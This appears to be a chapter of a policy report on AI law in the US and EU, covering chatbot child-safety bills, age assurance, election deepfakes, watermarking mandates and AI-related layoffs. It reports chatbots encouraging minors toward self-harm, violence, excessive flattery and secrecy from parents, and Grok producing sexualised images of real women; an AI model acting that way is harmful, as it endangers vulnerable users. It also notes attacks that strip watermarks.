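Not every child safety bill goes to the consumer protection committee. The GUARD Act creates crimes, so in the Senate it went to the Judiciary Committee, which handles criminal law and approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to commit self-harm or violence. Chatbots would also have to tell users of all ages that they are not human and have no professional credentials. The version Hawley introduced in 2025 required companies to verify ages with more than a typed birth date. Civil liberties groups say the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that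 would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

Other bills followed the expected route more closely. According to Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), the House has passed the KIDS Act, a children's online safety package sponsored by Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House members had added chatbot provisions to it. The tracker also lists two Senate bills that have cleared committee, Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act and Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes Cruz's bill in Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

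The SAFE KIDS Act is at an earlier stage. Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, unveiled it on 23 June 2026 as a federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control in chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Schiff also sponsors a bill to require federal approval of advanced models before release.

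### State chatbot laws

States have moved faster, helped by the White House's request that Congress exempt their child safety laws from any preemption. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) credits that request with encouraging both parties. The first laws, in 2025, mainly required chatbots to disclose that they were not human and to offer a crisis line to users who mentioned suicide. One of them, California's SB 243, also lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 in damages, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains.

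The 2026 laws are more ambitious. Georgia requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, and every hour for minors. Georgia, Colorado and Connecticut will require companies to offer tools for parents, according to Inside Privacy. Bills that have since become law in Washington, Oregon, Iowa and Georgia addressed emotional manipulation or features that keep users talking. South Carolina instead has a design code for online services, which requires yearly independent audits and public audit reports.

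In March the Future of Privacy Forum observed that most of these protections were reactive. A typical bill required the chatbot to offer help after a user expressed distress, but none required it to end a risky conversation automatically or limited session length. California has since adopted a time limit as part of the law that goes furthest towards regulating a chatbot before anyone can use it.

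### California's child safety audits

Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* reports that groups including Common Sense Media withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it during the session. These groups preferred AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that didn't meet strict conditions. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, reproduced in an analysis for the California Legislature, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but objected that the bill might effectively ban the technology for young people. He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

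OpenAI and Common Sense Media had meanwhile proposed competing ballot initiatives. In January 2026 they merged the two into a single initiative that would have required age assurance and parental controls, as Common Sense Media (2026) announced. It never reached the voters, and legislators took up the idea. Two bills with the same title, AB 2023 and SB 1119, each passed their first chamber. Senator Steve Padilla had AB 2023 moved to the inactive file on 30 August, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026). The legislature passed SB 1119 the next day, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and Newsom signed it on 10 September.

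The law is popularly known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after exchanges with ChatGPT. Committees on privacy, consumer protection and the judiciary held its hearings (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law places duties on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California (full text in GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Its definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243 and depends on whether a system can simulate a social relationship, so it may well cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

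From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot, and must take reasonable measures against the risks they find. If they rely only on public benchmarks, they must justify that choice. For children, the chatbot's default settings must turn off long-term memory and push notifications, and limit use to one hour at a sitting and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including romantic talk, excessive flattery and encouraging children to hide their use from parents.

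When a child seems likely to attempt suicide, the text lets an operator choose between notifying a parent through a linked account and connecting the child directly to a crisis line. Press reports described a stricter duty to alert parents.

Large operators must have an independent audit by January 2029 and every two years after that. They also need one before releasing a change that, by their own assessment, will increase the risk to children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor reviews documents and certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report "for cause", though the operator may redact trade secrets.

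Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could therefore cost $500 million. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction, and a family can sue over actual harm. These are serious tools for their purpose, but it is too early to know whether they will prevent suicides, since most have yet to take effect.

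### How age assurance works

Most of these protections apply only to children, so the company needs some way of telling who is a child.

The simplest method is self-declaration, or attestation, in which the user types a birth date or ticks a box. It costs almost nothing and collects little data, but a child can lie. Under California's Digital Age Assurance Act, the person setting up a phone enters the user's age, and the operating system or app store then sends each app an age bracket, such as 13 to 15. The user doesn't have to give every app an identity document, and a parent who sets up the phone will probably answer honestly. SB 1119 makes this signal the first source of age information for chatbots. It also lets a company skip the age check if it applies most of the children's protections to everyone.

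Companies can also estimate age from behaviour. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT and automatically moves users who seem to be under 18 into a teenage version. *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026) describes this system but gives no error rate.

There is better evidence on estimating age from face photographs. When NIST tested six algorithms in 2024, the most accurate had an average error of 3.1 years on a large set of visa photographs, compared with 4.3 years in a similar test in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. An error of three years makes it hard to tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, so companies often set the threshold well above 18, for instance at 25, and ask anyone who looks younger to prove their age in another way. This catches more minors, but many young adults still end up showing a document.

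Even a small error rate can affect many adults. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its age check misclassifies 5 percent of each group. Five minors get the adult version, and 45 adults get the children's version, where they make up almost a third of users.

The strictest method of checking a user's age matches an identity document to a live photograph. It fails when somebody has no document or borrows one, and it creates a store of sensitive data. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. Users may also discuss illness or sexuality with a chatbot, and a leak that linked those conversations to a passport would be worse than a leak of either alone.

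People can also avoid age checks by switching to services that don't have them. Lang and colleagues (2025) studied American states that require age checks on pornography sites. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 percent, while searches for the largest one that did not rose by 48 percent. Searches for VPNs, which can hide a user's location, rose by about 24 percent. The study measured searches by people of all ages, so it does not show how many children lost access. It suggests that an age check on one chatbot will lead some users to switch to another.

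The courts have not settled how far a state can require age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. But in 2011 it had struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because minors have free speech rights too. A chatbot that can write pornography and help with history homework falls somewhere between the two cases. In December 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age, comparing it to a law requiring bookshops to check every customer's age at the door.

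In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying measures that already failed on social media, and prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. But some default protections for children depend on knowing which users are children. Age assurance seems easier to defend when a mistake gives an adult a more cautious version of the chatbot than when it blocks someone altogether.

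A reasonably accurate age check can keep a lonely 13-year-old out of a sexual role-play and turn on time limits without any action by a parent. It does not change the model's dangerous capabilities, because it only controls which version a user sees. A 35-year-old who wants help attacking a hospital network will pass the check, and the company's own staff and anyone who steals the weights will never encounter it.

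Age checks can even make companies more permissive towards adults. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would allow verified adults more content, including erotica, as it introduced age-gating more fully. *OpenAI Announces "Erotica" for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office, treated this as proof of bad faith. A supporter of adult freedom could just as reasonably say that the purpose of an age check is to allow adults more.

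### Who lobbies for these laws

In *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026), AVPA, the trade association for companies that sell age checks, tracks which states are considering rules on minors' access. It noted in February that no state yet required age checks before people could use general AI tools. AVPA's members form an instrument constituency in Voß and Simons's sense, and can sell the same product to pornography sites, social networks and chatbot companies. Meta has separately pressed for app stores to do the checking, which would shift much of the work to Apple and Google.

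OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a similar bill in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, but within about a year the company endorsed SB 1119, including its age checks and audits. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens two weeks earlier, so it already offered some of what the law would demand of its competitors. Politico reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to reach Newsom in the week before the final vote, and that late amendments narrowed families' right to sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids' AI Chatbot Safety* found no clear link between Altman's outreach and the amendments, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the men had spoken directly that week.

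*Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Google has helped write state chatbot laws while seeking exemptions. Much of the industry's effort therefore goes into definitions, which determine the products a law covers. The industry was divided over SB 1119. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition that opposed the bill unless legislators made it less prescriptive, and a start-up group objected to its cost. Corporate support is thus weak evidence that a children's law is ineffective, since a large company may accept an expensive rule if it costs its smaller competitors more.

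### The five questions

| Question | Existing FTC and attorney general powers | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law bind developers? | Yes, if they deal with consumers | Yes, if they offer a companion chatbot themselves |
| Does it apply before release and to internal use? | Rarely before release, and hardly ever to internal use | Before public release, but not to workplace use |
| Can officials examine the model? | They can demand documents and answers | They get an audit summary, and the full report for cause |
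| Must incidents be reported? | No general duty | The public can complain to the state, but operators need not report |
| Can officials order a fix or a stop? | Through a settlement or court order, and at the FTC also an administrative order | The attorney general can seek an injunction |

SB 1119 does better than a critic of narrow laws might expect, especially on the first two questions, but its limits reflect its focus on child safety. A developer that only licenses its model to other companies does not count as an operator. The law also excludes chatbots that a company provides solely to its own staff, which is sensible in a children's law but leaves a frontier developer's internal use uncovered. It covers only harms that a child suffers from using the chatbot, so an operator could complete a flawless assessment without asking whether the model can design a pathogen.

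### Whether children's laws can reach frontier risks

The best argument for this route is that it establishes duties the industry has resisted elsewhere. Some of the companies that build frontier models will have to assess a chatbot before releasing it, record how they tested it and let an outsider inspect their files. Once a company has staff and procedures for this, a law that adds cyberattacks to the list of risks is a smaller step. SB 1119 accepts assessments and audits that a company performed for another law if their scope is similar, so some of the work could count toward both laws.

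Liability may push companies further than the written duties do. A family that sues can demand internal emails and test results, which may reveal what a company knew about a model in general. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the suit over Character.AI to continue and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. If damages become large enough, a developer might train flattery or encouragement of violence out of the underlying model, but it may find it cheaper to add filters for teenagers and leave the model unchanged. SB 1119 permits this, since it only requires reasonable measures for child users.

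The claim that these laws will build expertise in government is weaker. In May 2026, SB 1119 still required the attorney general to write standards for auditors and set up a process for qualified researchers, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law dropped both requirements. It requires auditors to be independent and competent, but the operator chooses and pays them, and they mainly check the operator's policies and practices against the act. Auditors and officials will learn a good deal about risk assessments and parental controls from this, but not how to test a model for dangerous knowledge or protect its weights from a foreign intelligence service. The first audits may also not arrive until 2029. South Carolina's yearly public reports could spread knowledge faster, because researchers and other states can read them.

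A case in Florida could go well beyond any of these statutes. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state's attorney general accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and violence, and has asked a court to stop the company from developing models without third-party guardrails. Such an order would apply during development, before release, and would come from ordinary litigation rather than a frontier law. If a judge granted the request, the remedy would have to fit the harm in the case. That could justify guardrails against coaching a teenager to commit violence, but would hardly support tests for whether the model can escape its developer's control.

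## The election and deepfake route

A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows someone saying or doing something they never said or did. Complaints about deepfakes of politicians go to bodies whose statutes cover campaign money, telephone calls or broadcasting, and none of these bodies has authority over political deepfakes as such. By contrast, an agency with broad power over companies receives complaints about chatbots that harm children.

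### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the law on money in federal campaigns. In July 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it for a rule confirming that the law's ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and decided on 19 September 2024 not to write one, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It instead adopted an interpretive rule, under which the ban is "technology neutral" and applies to AI as it does to a forged signature, and the commission will judge cases one by one. The political consultants' trade association, AAPC, reports in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* that the commission voted three to one against a rulemaking, with two abstentions, and five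 to one for the interpretive rule. The chairman stressed that the rule prohibited nothing new.

The existing ban covers only two kinds of fraud. A candidate or a candidate's agent may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them, and nobody may pretend to speak for a candidate or party to raise money. If an independent political action committee posts a fake recording of a senator taking a bribe, the ban does not apply, because the committee is not a rival candidate's agent and is not collecting donations in the senator's name. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* reports that even supporters of a new rule accepted that the first part of the ban applies only to candidates and their agents. Several commissioners doubted that they could go further. According to the Congressional Research Service, a draft decision that three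 of them proposed in August 2024 listed lack of statutory authority among its reasons.

In *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), two commissioners who backed the rule, called it "a small piece of the puzzle". They hoped Congress would pass bipartisan bills approved that summer by the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election law, but none became law.

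Since spring 2025 the FEC has been unable to enforce even the narrow ban. It needs four commissioners to approve enforcement or issue advisory opinions, and it has two. The 2026 midterm elections therefore took place without a working federal campaign regulator. By December 2026 the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of them close to the five-year limit for bringing them (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). On 1 December the Senate Rules Committee sent two Republican nominees to the full Senate. If the Senate confirms them, the commission will have two members from each party and will still need four votes to act, so either party could block a deepfake case.

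### Robocalls and broadcast advertisements

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) acted faster on a different part of the problem, robocalls. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. In February the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which already restricted robocalls with artificial voices unless the recipient had agreed to them. The FCC could now fine callers who used cloned voices and block the phone companies that carried their calls.

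Both agencies had applied an old statute to a new technology. This worked better for the FCC because the 1991 act regulates calls by the kind of voice they use, whoever makes them, while the campaign statute depends on who is pretending to speak for whom. Still, the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls, $6 million for using a false caller ID, and a state jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. That same month the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* that district courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 act in civil enforcement cases. A judge hearing a lawsuit over a cloned voice can now decide independently what "artificial" means.

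In July 2024 the FCC proposed a rule for political advertisements on radio and television. Stations would have to ask whether an advertisement contained AI-generated content and, if it did, disclose this on air and in their public political files. The on-air announcement would come immediately before or during the advertisement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule would not ban AI-generated content. For candidates' own advertisements, the FCC could do little more than require disclosure, because the Communications Act forbids stations to censor them. The proposal also left out streaming services, over which the FCC acknowledged it had no authority, according to ABC News' *FCC pursues new rules for AI in political ads*.

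The FEC's chairman, Sean Cooksey, wrote to the FCC that parts of the plan fell within his agency's "exclusive jurisdiction" and could lead to a court fight. The FCC cited the Communications Act and a 2002 campaign finance law. FIRE, a free speech group, also argued that the FCC lacked the power to adopt the rule.

Party explains the positions in this dispute better than rivalry between the agencies does. Cooksey, a Republican on the FEC, had the support of Brendan Carr, a Republican on the FCC. The FCC's Democratic chairwoman had the support of the FEC's Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, who wrote that no single agency had the jurisdiction or capacity to handle the whole issue. Within months of claiming jurisdiction over the subject, the FEC also declined to write a rule of its own.

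Carr, who had voted against the proposal, became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, and the agency has not adopted it. In September 2026 the United States still had no federal rules on AI in elections, and campaigns were working with "outdated rules written for other problems", according to Shapanka in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

### State laws in court

More than half of the states have passed laws on political deepfakes. California's became the main test of how far such laws can go.

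In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "deep state puppet". Elon Musk reposted it, and it received more than 100 million views. Governor Newsom wrote that such a video should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2655 and AB 2839. His reaction can at most have sped up AB 2655, which dates from February 2024, five months before the video. That date comes from the references in the challengers' appeal brief, by the legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2026), although the brief presents both laws as a response to the video.

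AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to give residents a way to report deceptive election content and to answer each report within 36 hours. In the 120 days before an election, they had to remove a reported fake within 72 hours if it was likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. At other times, or if the fake appeared in an advertisement, they had to label it. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to enforce these duties.

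AB 2839 applied to the people who distributed the material. It let anyone who received a deceptive fake sue for damages, and it allowed satire only with a disclaimer.

The two laws failed on different grounds. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez held that Section 230 overrode AB 2655. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) bars the state from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble, but does not decide whether the law also violates free speech. California then agreed not to enforce it against other online services while disputing the ruling. In January 2026 the state asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate the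 law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Kohls's lawyers had listed no decision by that August.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down AB 2839 on free speech grounds, nine days after the first judgment. The court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free speech law, which requires a state to show that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive way to serve it. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes and cited the New Hampshire calls. But the law punished fakes that might harm a candidate and not flattering ones, and it let almost anyone sue without having suffered harm. The disclaimer for satire did not resolve the free speech problem, because compelled labels would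 "kill the joke". Mendez also found the law too vague.

A narrower law might survive. Mendez suggested covering only false statements about when, where or how to vote, or only speech that actually intimidates voters or interferes with voting. He also suggested allowing only harmed candidates to sue. Such a law would probably cover the New Hampshire calls but not the Harris video. In January 2026 a federal judge struck down Hawaii's deepfake law in a case brought by The Babylon Bee, a satirical site that was also a plaintiff in California.

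Disclosure rules for campaigns have done better. Neither California lawsuit challenged AB 2355, which requires a disclosure on political advertisements made with AI. In Indiana, Mike Braun's campaign for governor ran a television advertisement in October 2024 with a doctored image of his opponent's supporters. State law let the person depicted sue over an undisclosed fake, and the campaign added a disclaimer, according to MultiState. Campaigns are easy to identify and find, and they have lawyers, so they tend to comply. Lindenbaum and Broussard doubted that a foreign adversary would comply.

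It is hard to say how much harm these laws could have prevented. The challengers to AB 2655 say California never showed that the law's targets had deceived a single voter. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found no deceptive intent in half of the cases and argued that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Their sample came from known cases, so it would miss any undetected fakes.

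### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress did pass a deepfake law to protect people depicted in sexual images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find copies.

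Senator Amy Klobuchar was a lead sponsor of both this act and one of the election bills that the Rules Committee approved in 2024. The election bill met objections about political speech and never passed the Senate. The intimate-image bill went through the Commerce Committee and passed the House by 409 votes to 2. Members of both parties could imagine the victim as a constituent's daughter, and a ban on such images does not restrict criticism of politicians.

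The different frame also brought in a stronger enforcer, the FTC. Under the act, a platform that fails to remove an image is treated as having broken a specific FTC rule, so the agency can seek fines for a first offence. Congress could also impose a removal duty that California could not, because Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws but not new federal ones.

Critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warn that the 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to remove lawful images without checking, and that the act lacks a strong safeguard against false requests. Their warning gained some support in March 2025, when Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too.

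The act still leaves out the companies that make the image generators, unless they also run a platform where people share content. In January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were producing large numbers of sexualised images of real women. The act could punish those who published the images and, from May, require X to remove them on request, but it did not require xAI to stop Grok from making them.

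### How watermarks work

A watermarking mandate places a duty on the developer. Companies mark AI content in two main ways, and under the laws they are generally expected to combine methods.

The simpler way is to attach a signed record to the file that states which tool made it and when. The record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the content, so software can check whether anyone has changed the file since. The record can hold a lot of information, but a website can discard it while processing an upload.

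A watermark is in the content itself. In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) trained one neural network to hide a 48-bit message in an image through changes too small to see, and another to read it back. They altered the images during training, for example by cropping and compressing them, so that the second network learned to read the message even after ordinary editing. They then adjusted the last stage of an image generator so that every picture it made contained the message.

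Detection is a statistical test. An unmarked image will match about half of the 48 bits by chance. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, it will wrongly flag about one unmarked image in three million, and it will still detect a marked image that has lost seven bits. At that rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked images a day would wrongly flag about 300 of them. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more damaged marks.

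A text watermark is hidden in the choice of words. Before choosing each word, the generator uses a secret key to sort the possible words into two groups, and it slightly favours one group. Someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words. If the groups are equal in size, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 favoured words, and 140 would be very unlikely by chance. The method works poorly on short texts and on facts that can be worded only one way.

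A detector normally recognises only the marks it was built for, so one company's tool may find nothing in an image from another company's generator. Failure to detect a mark therefore does not show that a picture is real.

### California's SB 942 and Article 50

Newsom signed SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, in September 2024, the same month he vetoed S.B. 1047. The act covers companies whose publicly accessible AI generators have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden, hard-to-remove mark in the images, video and audio their systems generate, offer users a visible mark, and provide a free detection tool (Williams, *California Legislative Session Roundup*, 2024). Text is exempt. Companies that license their systems must require licensees to keep the marks working, and must revoke the licence of any licensee that disables them (National Law Review, *California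 Governor Signs 18 AI Bills into Law*, 2024). The penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation.

The law was due to take effect in January 2026, but a later act, AB 853, moved the date to 2 August 2026 and added requirements. From 2027, large platforms must show users the origin information in a file and may not knowingly remove it. Websites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer a generator that does not mark its output. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must let users mark authentic recordings.

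Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also began to apply on 2 August 2026, though an amendment gave providers of generators already on the market a few more months to mark their output. Providers must make generated text, as well as images, audio and video, detectable as artificial, using methods that are effective, robust and compatible with one another as far as technically feasible. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for satire and art. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

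Hidden marks are also easier to defend in an American court than AB 2839's disclaimers, because they do not interrupt a joke and SB 942 requires them regardless of what the content says about a candidate.

### Compliance and survival

Before these duties took effect, most companies fell short of them. *Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch et al., 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 38 percent had adequate machine-readable marks and 18 percent had visible deepfake labels.

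Platforms made little use of the marks that existed. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with an attached origin record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The publication Indicator posted 516 pieces of AI content on several platforms that month and found that about 30 percent were labelled. These results are a baseline for judging the mandates, but they don't show how well companies now comply.

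Watermarks embedded in the content survive ordinary editing much better than records attached to it. Fernandez and colleagues cropped watermarked images to a tenth of their content and still detected the watermark in more than 90 percent of them, with fewer than one false alarm in a million. Deliberate attacks can still remove watermarks. At a 2024 contest held with NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, the winning team removed about 95 percent of them with little visible damage to the images.

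A watermark is useful against careless or indifferent people, who probably account for most of the synthetic images people see. It could help a newspaper trace a picture that a supporter made in an ordinary app and shared without a label, but it is weak protection against a foreign intelligence service a week before an election.

### Who promotes provenance standards

The main standard for attached records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the verification company Truepic founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, Meta, OpenAI and others joined later. Members support the standard for different reasons. Adobe builds the records into the software it sells, the BBC wants audiences to recognise its real footage, and AI developers can show legislators a safeguard that doesn't limit what their models can do.

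In August 2024 OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill on provenance and watermarks, while opposing S.B. 1047, which would have imposed safety duties. AB 3211 died without a final vote. OpenAI's positions do not prove that it wanted one bill to replace the other, since a company can sincerely favour labels and object to safety duties on their merits.

The coalition fits Voß and Simons's description of an instrument constituency, and its tool has been proposed as a remedy for several harms. Supporters have presented provenance marks as protection for voters, and the COPIED Act, a 2024 Senate bill, presented them partly as protection for artists and journalists whose work AI companies use. *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that labelling through metadata appeared again in a batch of congressional bills in July 2026, almost none of them likely to pass.

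### The five questions

| Question | Political deepfake rules | TAKE IT DOWN Act | SB 942 and Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law bind developers? | No, mainly campaigns, callers, broadcasters and platforms | Only if they also run a covered platform | Yes |
| Does it apply before release and to internal use? | No | No | Marks must work at release, but no official checks first, and SB 942 omits internal systems |
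| Can officials examine the model? | No | The FTC can demand records about removals | They can test its output, and EU authorities can demand documents |
| Must incidents be reported? | No | Victims notify the platform, which need not tell officials | No |
| Can officials order a fix or a stop? | Courts can order some posts removed or labelled | The FTC can seek fines and orders over removals | California can seek daily fines, and EU authorities can order a correction or withdrawal |

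The watermarking mandates are the only part of this route that consistently binds developers, and a broader law could reuse some of their provisions. SB 942 makes a developer responsible for what its licensees do with a safeguard, and AB 853 extends responsibility to the sites that distribute models. A frontier law could assign responsibility in the same way to keep protections against cyberattacks in place after a developer licenses its model.

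But the duty covers only whether people can recognise a model's output as artificial. A developer could mark every image while its model found ways into hospital networks, and SB 942 would not apply to the code the model wrote. California's threshold is also based on monthly users, not capability, so a popular app that turns pet photos into cartoons can fall under the law, while a far more capable model that a company keeps for its own researchers does not.

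## The jobs and household costs route

Economic complaints about AI go to offices that have little to do with technology. In Congress, the House Education and Workforce Committee and the Senate's labour committee handle most bills about lost jobs, and the Department of Labor administers the resulting laws. A plan to tax automation goes to Ways and Means in the House, Finance in the Senate, and then the Treasury. Complaints about household electricity bills go to the energy committees, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the state commissions that set retail prices.

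### Layoff notices

The WARN Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects 50 or more workers at one site, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*. The notice goes to the workers and to state and local officials, and it usually does not have to give a reason. The Department of Labor writes the regulations but does not enforce them. Workers who received no notice have to sue to recover up to 60 days' pay and benefits.

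Some evidence suggests that notice helps laid-off workers. Economists studying Sweden found that those with longer notice spent less time out of work and got better-paid jobs. But American employers often ignore their duty to give it. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that employers had given notice in only about a third of the layoffs that seemed to require it.

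New York has its own WARN Act, which covers companies with as few as 50 employees. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that the state labour department would start asking employers about AI to gather data on how technology affects workers (Clark and Foreman, *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*). Since March 2025 the notice form has had a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and employers who tick it are asked to name the technology.

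About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had blamed AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. AI may have caused very few layoffs, but employers also have good reasons to leave the box empty, since a tick could attract reporters and nobody checks the answer. A company that stops hiring junior staff files no notice. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers had publicly attributed to AI. The two figures cover different places and periods, and a chief executive may credit AI in front of investors to make an ordinary cut look better.

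The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would fill some of these gaps. Every quarter, large companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, calls for disclosure when AI is a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Both proposals depend on the employer's own account of whether AI was the cause. The department could compare those accounts with the wage records that employers already file for unemployment insurance, which would at least show whether a company was shrinking.

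### Automated management

Some employers use software to set schedules and quotas, score workers or choose whom to discipline. California's 2021 law on warehouse quotas requires employers to tell workers what their quotas are and bans any quota that keeps them from taking breaks or using the toilet. The state's Labor Commissioner enforces the law and fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024. So officials can police a quota without understanding the software that calculated it. The fine does not show that warehouse work became safer.

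A broader California bill, SB 7, would have barred employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden businesses that used harmless tools. The EU has gone further for platform workers, such as Uber drivers. Its 2024 directive requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss them. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, so its effects can't be judged yet. They will depend largely on how seriously companies take the review, since a manager with 200 cases a day may approve whatever the software recommends.

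### Retraining, taxes and transfers

The Department of Labor pays for retraining through state and local agencies, but the evidence that retraining raises earnings is mixed. A large randomised evaluation of the main federal programme found that people who were offered money for training did not earn more over the next 30 months than people who were offered only help from staff. Programmes that screen applicants and train them for particular local industries have raised earnings by 12 to 34 percent in randomised trials. Those trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers moving into jobs that employers were trying to fill. It's unclear whether the same method would work for a displaced accountant, because a trainer would have to guess which office jobs AI won't replace.

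Tax policy may affect how many jobs companies automate. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of more than 25 percent and, after the 2017 tax cuts, equipment and software at about 5 percent. They argued that this gap encourages companies to replace workers even where a machine is barely better. Their case for changing the tax system rests on an economic model, since there is very little experience with taxes aimed at automation. In 2025 Congress moved the other way and expanded tax breaks for research and new investment.

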